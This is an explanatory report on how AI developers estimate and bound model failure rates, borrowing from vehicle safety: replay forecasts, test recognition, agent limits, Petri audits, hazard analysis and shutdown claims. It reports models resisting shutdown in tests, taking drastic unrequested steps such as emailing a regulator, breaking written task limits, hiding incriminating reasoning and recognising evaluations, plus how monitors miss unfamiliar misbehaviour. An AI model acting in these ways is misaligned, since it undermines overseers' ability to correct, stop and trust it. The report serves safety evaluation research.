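Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five, but the one for the calculator trick was 21 times too low. Twelve of the 20 were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

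Replay forecasts were more useful when rates changed substantially. Of the 11 rates that rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay forecast was closer than the previous rate for eight. Over three releases, replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 out of 13 such changes in harmful content, while OpenAI's usual tests with deliberately difficult prompts predicted seven. This is an advance because a developer deciding whether to release a model most needs to know about large changes, although one who trusted the calculator forecast would have been badly misled.

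Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real service. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Replaying more conversations would not have reduced these errors, just as more runs in a biased driving simulator do not remove its bias. Engineers can correct such differences, though, and Williams and colleagues say they have since fixed the likely main cause.

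Replay can't measure the rarest failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real answers and found none. They calculate that this rules out only kinds that occur in more than about three in 100,000 answers, assuming their audit catches every kind that appears at least ten times. At a billion answers a day, a kind of misbehaviour just below that limit would occur nearly 30,000 times a day.

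Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can replay public conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by a factor of about three on average, which is surprisingly good for such old data. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest.

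### Long tasks are not a series of separate trials

Software engineers can often treat requests as independent because the system's memory resets between them. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this assumption fails for long conversations and agents, where later steps depend on earlier ones through memory and tools. If an agent wrongly concludes early on that it may delete a user's files, many of its later steps may be harmful for the same reason.

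The independent trials are then the tasks, not the steps. If each task has 500 steps, 30 million steps without a failure are only 60,000 tasks. The developer can claim a failure rate below one in 20,000 tasks, which is much weaker than one in ten million. Even the tasks may not be independent if many of them involve the same code or the same customer.

Agents are also harder to replay. A coding agent may read files, change them and send requests over a network, and the files may have changed since the original task. Running an unreleased model on the real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore uses another model to simulate the tools' responses, with access to a copy of the code from the time of the original task. A model asked to identify the real final stretch of work chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the simulating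 model lacked this access, the figure was only 11.6%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence of an improvement on the kind of work OpenAI's own staff do, but even a failure that never appeared in 54,000 independent tasks could still occur as often as once in 18,000 tasks. The card cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Anthropic also replays transcripts from its coding agent, Claude Code, to look for destructive actions.

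### What counts as a failure, and compared with whom?

A crash is usually easy to recognise, but an answer about medicines or computer security may help one person and be dangerous in the hands of another. Developers typically use another model to judge answers, so the measured failure rate depends on that model's instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test of a monitor that rates coding agents' misbehaviour from 0 to 4. When researchers removed the description of a known category of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, it still rated 95% of the serious cases at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3. Human reviewers mainly look at levels 3 and 4, so a count of serious failures could miss most cases of a kind that nobody has described yet.

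The same card estimates that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's answers might break the company's harassment policy, before other safeguards act. No comparable figure exists for people, because nobody counts how often an adviser or colleague would write something similar under the same provocation. Developers mostly compare a model with its predecessor, which can show that it has improved but not that it is safe enough.

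An average over ordinary use is also a poor measure of the risk from attackers. If a request produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, someone who sends it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting one. They can then publish the wording, which may work on every copy of the model. OpenAI tests for persistence with an automated attacker that adjusts its approach over several turns, and passes the model only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. This measure is stricter than an average, but it applies only to the attackers OpenAI has built.

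### When a model recognises the test

The calculation for 30 million requests assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in real use, but models can often distinguish the two. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It classified 99% to 100% of the records from ordinary tests as tests, largely because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It also classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests.

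If a model recognised 99% of the 30 million tests and never failed those, only the other 300,000 would provide any evidence. The upper limit on its failure rate would rise from one in ten million to one in 100,000, or up to 10,000 failures a day at a billion requests a day. This is the worst case, because a model can recognise a test without behaving any differently.

Most evidence so far suggests that recognising a test has only a small effect on a model's behaviour. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that such remarks had limited effect. It also cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who compared how often models complied with requests when they seemed to be under observation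 and when they did not. The rates differed by more than 1% in only five of 25 models.

*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that models refused more often when they mentioned being tested. If suspecting a test caused the refusals, tests would overstate the models' safety. But this is only a correlation, and an obviously dangerous request might both look like a test and invite a refusal. The paper also found that a model's suspicion that its abilities are being tested can change separately from its suspicion that its safety is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, likewise argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they state which kind of awareness they measured.

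Searching a model's written reasoning for such remarks may also miss cases. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the model's internal activity suggested it was considering that it might be in a test. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

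For rare failures, even a small difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use matters. A study that can detect a gap of 1% would miss a model that failed once in 100,000 real requests and never in a test. Replay largely avoids such differences for common failures, because the model classifies replayed conversations as tests no more often than real ones. But to study failures too rare to appear in a replay, developers have to invent situations, such as an opportunity to deceive the people overseeing the model. In Williams and colleagues' tests of this kind, GPT-5.2 classified 99.99% of the records as tests when asked, and mentioned being tested in 27% of them unprompted.

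## Can the situations a general-purpose AI will meet be bounded or listed?

When failures are too rare to count, a car developer can still restrict where the car drives, search for scenarios in which it fails, and analyse its hazards. Researchers have tried all three with language models and agents. The methods suit an agent with one narrow job, because its developer can decide in advance what the agent can access. They are much harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because people give it tasks its developer never thought of.

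### An operational design domain for a language model

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed extending the operational design domain from cars to AI in general. Khlaaf argues that without one, nobody can evaluate the risks of a general model, because it has too many possible applications. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not a "generic" vehicle for every purpose. A company that uses one model in both medicine and journalism should likewise assess the risks of each use separately.

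Khlaaf's domain has five categories: the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm can arise, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and assets such as data and money. The application category alone lists 17 areas, from law to conservation. The categories make a good checklist for finding hazards, but they are hard to use as limits while the system is running. A car can compare the rain with a limit of 2.5 mm an hour, but a chatbot whose domain excludes law has no similar measurement for deciding whether helping someone with a letter to their landlord counts as law.

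*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a limit that software could enforce. Its domain for an agent covers the agent's physical surroundings, what the agent can sense, the context (such as the time of day), who has authorised what, and social rules such as privacy. Inside the domain, further limits apply to the agent's level of autonomy, the tools it may use, and how far it may go before a checkpoint. In the paper's example, a caregiver asks a robot controlled by a language model to visit three rooms before 15:00. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the system blocks that visit and allows the others.

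Separate checks would cover the plan, the surroundings and the execution. If each check has a 99% chance of succeeding, all three have at least a 97% chance of succeeding together, even if their failures are related. Justifying the 99% is the hard part, because an agent's steps aren't independent trials.

Experts usually write operational design domains by hand. Ryan and McDermid (2024) point out in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that such a domain depends on human understanding of what can vary. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving it from data instead. For a general-purpose model, those data would be the requests people have made so far, but people start asking for new things whenever a more capable model comes out.

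### Which limits can software enforce?

Companies can restrict an agent by task, tools, permissions or user group. These restrictions differ in how easily anyone can check them.

| Restriction | Who or what checks it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Task, such as "only help with flight bookings" | Usually the model itself or another model | Unclear requests, or a harmful way of doing a permitted task |
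| Tools | Software that blocks all other tools | The agent puts the wrong thing in a permitted email |
| Permissions | The file system or the company's access controls | The agent misuses data that it is allowed to read |
| User group | A login or an age check | People share accounts, or an approved user asks for something harmful |

Commercial products already include several of these limits. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code has a blocklist for tools and commands, and the coding agent Devin works in an isolated environment and can access only certain code repositories. Developers can also write rules in plain language, which takes little effort, but these rules work only if the model follows them.

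Models can comply poorly with written instructions. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 30 computer security tasks with written limits on what they were allowed to do. By design, an agent could reach the goal of each task only by breaking the limits. The models stayed within them in 34.4% to 86.7% of trials, and models of similar ability differed widely. A formal list of rules worked no better than a casual message. Violations should be less common in ordinary work, where there is usually a permitted way to finish the task, but a developer still can't rely on a written instruction to prevent them.

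Blocking tools is more reliable because the blocking software sits outside the model, but it still leaves an enormous number of possible situations. An agent that makes ten calls with three tools can produce 59,049 different sequences, few enough for a computer to check each one. With 20 tools and 50 calls, there are about 10⁶⁵ sequences, too many to check. Even an agent whose only tool is email can write anything in a message. Similarly, a car restricted to dry roads can still meet a child running out from behind a van.

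### Stopping halfway through a task

A chatbot can refuse a request outside its domain, usually without leaving anything unfinished. But an agent may be partway through a task when it leaves its domain. If it stops after moving 6,000 of 10,000 customer records from one database to another, neither database is complete, and staff who don't know this may bill some customers twice and others not at all. Finishing the transfer might be safer, just as driving slowly to the next exit can be safer than stopping on a motorway.

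Bensalem and colleagues suggest restricting the agent's plan, handing over to a person or moving to a minimal risk condition, a term from automated driving. For a software agent, that condition depends on what the agent has already done. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) distinguishes operations that only read data from those that are reversible, compensatable or irreversible. For example, an agent can reverse a file rename and compensate for a wrong charge with a refund, but it can't unsend an email that a customer has read.

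*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends that agents take irreversible actions only with human approval or a verifiable way to roll them back. Engineers can also group steps so that all or none take effect, as banks do with transfers between accounts. The agent can then stop safely between groups. Grouping works inside a database, but not for a series of emails to different people.

Frequent checkpoints reduce how much work someone may have to undo. If an agent stops for review every 20 steps, at most 20 steps can go wrong before someone checks them. But people who have to approve something every minute soon stop reading what they approve, so a developer can't make the system safe just by adding checkpoints.

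### Models that write test situations for other models

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates the search for situations in which a language model misbehaves. A researcher describes what to test in a plain-language "seed instruction". An auditor model then fills in the details and simulates both the user and the results of any tools that the tested model calls. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception, and researchers read the most worrying ones.

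A seed instruction in Petri resembles a functional scenario in driving, and a finished conversation resembles a concrete one. But Petri has no equivalent of the logical scenario, which sets a range for every parameter, so nobody can calculate what share of possible conversations it has tried. Researchers can use the judge's score as a guide, much like a robustness value, but the score is a model's judgement on a scale from 1 to 10, not a distance in metres.

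Car testers can sometimes use the distance between two scenarios to show that every scenario between them is safe. Bensalem and colleagues point out that nobody has a suitable measure of distance for the meanings that language models handle. Similar wording is not a reliable measure, because changing one word can reverse a request's meaning, and the same request can be made in entirely different words. A good answer to one request is therefore weak evidence that the model will answer another well, even if the two look similar.

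In the first trial of Petri, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Some models, placed as agents in fictional companies, tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. They sometimes did this even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the sea. Anthropic suggests that the models may have been following familiar story patterns more than trying to prevent harm. If the researchers had tested only serious crimes, they could easily have missed that models also report harmless acts.

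Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) increased the number of seed instructions to 181 and compared newer models. Anthropic warns that the scores mainly show how models compare, because the absolute values depend on which situations the researchers happened to include. Like the share of difficult driving scenarios that a car fails, the scores don't measure how often failures occur in ordinary use. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people will see the results as neutral. The UK's AI Security Institute uses Petri to study whether models might sabotage AI research.

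### What replaces physics?

A driving simulator includes the laws of physics, so a simulated lorry can't stop instantly unless the simulator has a fault. But an auditor model can write any email or tool result, including ones no real company would produce. Researchers therefore judge realism by comparing tests with records of real use.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from a Petri test and one from real use, and asked which was real. The "realism win rate" is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the test, and it would be about 50% if the judge couldn't tell the two apart. In coding tests that tempted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to cheat, the rate was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when the auditor could use system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model),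 tool definitions and code from real projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often with these resources as without them.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the auditor write several drafts of each action, and a copy of the tested model criticised them and chose the most realistic. This raised the realism win rate from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5, so even the improved tests were easy to tell from real use.

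Realism also affected which failures the tests found. In the original tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic, unrequested steps, such as emailing a regulator when a manager bluntly told it to ignore wrongdoing and no one else was available. The more realistic tests didn't create that situation, and the model raised its concerns inside the company instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused openly harmful requests, but it sometimes went along with harm hidden in routine work. A developer using only the original tests might have tried to fix the wrong behaviour.

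Ahlqvist and colleagues also spent a similar amount of computing on longer searches, with 235 auditor turns instead of 30. These found worse behaviour, but in less realistic situations. Developers of automated vehicles face the same trade-off when a search algorithm controls a pedestrian.

Making a test more realistic can also hide a failure. Anthropic found that some models took fewer unrequested actions in the improved Petri tests, apparently because they missed or ignored temptations that came later in the conversation, among more ordinary material. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) also found that giving the auditor a codebase sometimes reduced the behaviour the auditor was trying to produce. A lower score may therefore reflect a less effective test rather than a better-behaved model.

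Another weakness of the realism win rate as a replacement for physics is that a faithful test of a real emergency could score badly just because emergencies are unusual. In Kissane and colleagues' study, the judge tended to rate real but harmful conversations as less realistic than ordinary coding sessions. The win rate also doesn't measure how often a situation occurs, so testers can't use it to weight failures by frequency and calculate a failure rate, as they can for cut-ins using recorded traffic.

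### Harm without a malfunction

The central idea of SOTIF, that a system can cause harm without malfunctioning, also applies to AI. Khlaaf criticises AI developers for judging safety by whether a system does what they intended. Safety engineers also look for harm that a system causes while meeting its specification. An AI sales agent might do exactly what its owner wants and talk people into debts they can't repay.

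*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar agent. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting, and accepts the agent's offer to move the meeting. The agent then emails the user's colleagues and reveals the reason for the change. In the terms of ISO 21448, the functional insufficiency is that the agent doesn't reliably recognise private information, and the triggering condition is a clash between a private appointment and a shared meeting. No part has broken and nobody has attacked the system.

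Doshi and colleagues adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method already common in aviation, to find such hazards. They list the people affected, what each could lose, and which actions by the agent could cause the loss. They derive two rules from this analysis. The agent must not email anyone details that should be kept private from that person, and it must notify everyone due to attend an event after changing it. Software outside the agent enforces the rules by checking each tool call before it runs.

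They then described the agent and its tools in Alloy, a language for mathematical models of software. Alloy's analyser checks every sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data without the rules, but found none when the rules were applied. Like the proof of a safe following distance, this result covers sequences that nobody has imagined. It also depends on assumptions, in particular that every piece of information is labelled correctly. If the calendar labels the medical appointment "public", the agent can follow the rules and still reveal it.

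Doshi and colleagues deliberately chose an agent with one task. They argue that general-purpose agents are hard to secure because precise safety requirements are hard to state for something with such a wide scope. Nobody could write rules like the two calendar rules for every task people give a general assistant.

Developers of the most advanced models could still look for hazards more systematically. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that their safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no structured method for identifying hazards. A safety case covers only identified risks, so Mylius argues that a safety case made without such a method can't provide high assurance that no important risk is missing.

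STPA may help without requiring much work. In a Google pilot study that Mylius cites, two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects in an existing service. Doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But the method can't guarantee a complete list either, because analysts can examine only the parts and interactions they include in their model of the system. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adds that the method needs adapting for AI, partly because what an AI system can do is often probabilistic.

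### For and against borrowing from vehicle safety

Koopman argues that the lessons of robotaxis apply to anything with AI in it (Center for Auto Safety's *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman*). Missy Cummings, a former fighter pilot who has worked for the US vehicle safety regulator, makes a similar case. Cummings, in *Deploying AI*, draws five lessons from self-driving cars:

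- Human errors in operation give way to human errors in coding.
- Failures can take surprising forms.
- Estimating probabilities is not the same as using judgement under uncertainty.
- Maintaining an AI system matters as much as creating it.
- Developers should consider the whole system around the AI.

The causes of Waymo's school-bus violations included a software update and a remote assistant's wrong answer. A company that runs language models can guard against similar causes of failure without listing every situation its models will meet. For example, it can test each update against the previous release and include human reviewers in its hazard analysis.

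Specific techniques are harder to transfer. Khlaaf warns against using hardware methods, which assume parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software fails because of its design, and fails again whenever the same conditions recur. Some methods for checking conventional software don't transfer either, because the design of a machine learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. Cars with learned detectors have the same problem, but engineers can at least surround the detector with conventional brakes and a formula for following distance.

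Koopman (2025) also sees a problem with the safety case itself. *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* notes that a British defence standard defines a safety case in terms of "a given operating environment", but autonomous vehicles operate in environments that change and that nobody has fully defined. The objection is stronger for a general-purpose assistant, whose users can turn from tax returns to chemistry in the same conversation.

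A restricted domain also covers only the product, not the model inside it. An airline can limit its booking assistant to a few tools, but the same model may be available elsewhere with many more. If the developer has published the model's weights, anyone can run it without the airline's restrictions. Assessing each use separately, as Khlaaf recommends, therefore makes sense for the airline, but the model's developer still needs to assess dangerous abilities that someone could use outside any approved domain.

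### "This agent will accept being shut down in any situation"

Taken literally, this claim covers every possible situation, so tests can refute it but never prove it. It also needs a definition of "accept". If someone presses stop while the agent is moving customer records, and the agent takes another 20 seconds to finish the current batch, it could be stopping safely or resisting.

A testable version of the shutdown requirement might give the agent 30 seconds after the command to carry out only clean-up steps from an approved list. It would also forbid the agent from doing anything, before or after the command, to prevent or reverse the shutdown. Meeting this requirement doesn't make the agent safe if nobody sends the command. An analyst using STPA would ask what happens if the command is missing, comes at a bad moment, comes too late or doesn't last long enough, for instance because someone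 restarts the agent before finding the fault.

If the agent's domain is restricted, the claim only has to cover a described set of situations. Suppose the agent works for one company, can't change its own permissions or start programs on other machines, and runs under a separate program that can shut it down. Engineers can check that program by conventional means, as they can the simple controller that takes over from a car's complex one. They could then prove that, as long as these assumptions hold, the program can stop the agent at any time, whatever the model does.

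This would prove that people can stop the agent, but not that the agent accepts being stopped. The difference matters when an assumption behind the proof is false. For example, if a permitted coding tool can start a job on another server, that job may continue after the agent has stopped. An agent with email access could also try to persuade the person in charge not to press the stop button, without breaking any technical limits.

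A search for counterexamples can refute the literal claim about "any situation". Kissane and colleagues used Petri to place Claude Sonnet 4 in a scenario where it received alerts that it would be shut down and had a chance to prevent this. They chose that model because it had often tried to prevent shutdown in earlier tests by Lynch and colleagues. Since simulated situations count as situations, the claim was already false for that model.

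It is harder to judge whether the model would do the same in real use. The realism win rate for the shutdown scenario was near zero, even when the auditor had real prompts and tools. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real material to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. The scenario itself, more than the details around it, made the test recognisable. If a model accepts shutdown in such a test, that is also weak evidence of what it would do in real use, since it may have recognised the test.

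A company could instead estimate how often an agent resists shutdown. People stop agents often, so it could collect a lot of data. If it logged 300,000 independent, ordinary shutdowns without resistance, it could claim with 95% confidence that the agent resists fewer than one in 100,000 such shutdowns. But most of these would be routine, such as a user closing a finished session. The worrying cases are those where the agent learns of the shutdown in advance, has a way to prevent it, and can't finish its task if it stops.

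Suppose one shutdown in a million is like this, and the agent resists in half of them (invented figures). The chance of seeing any resistance in the 300,000 shutdowns would be only 14%. The company could simulate 3,000 of the worrying cases and, if the agent accepted shutdown in all of them, claim that it resists in fewer than one in 1,000 cases of that type. This claim would hold only if the simulated cases were representative of the real ones and the agent behaved the same in both. That is a lot to assume when a judge can tell which case is the test in four pairs out of five.

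If the company replaces the model, the proof about the separate program still holds as long as the agent's tools and permissions stay the same. The count of ordinary shutdowns becomes much weaker evidence, as a car's mileage does after a software update.
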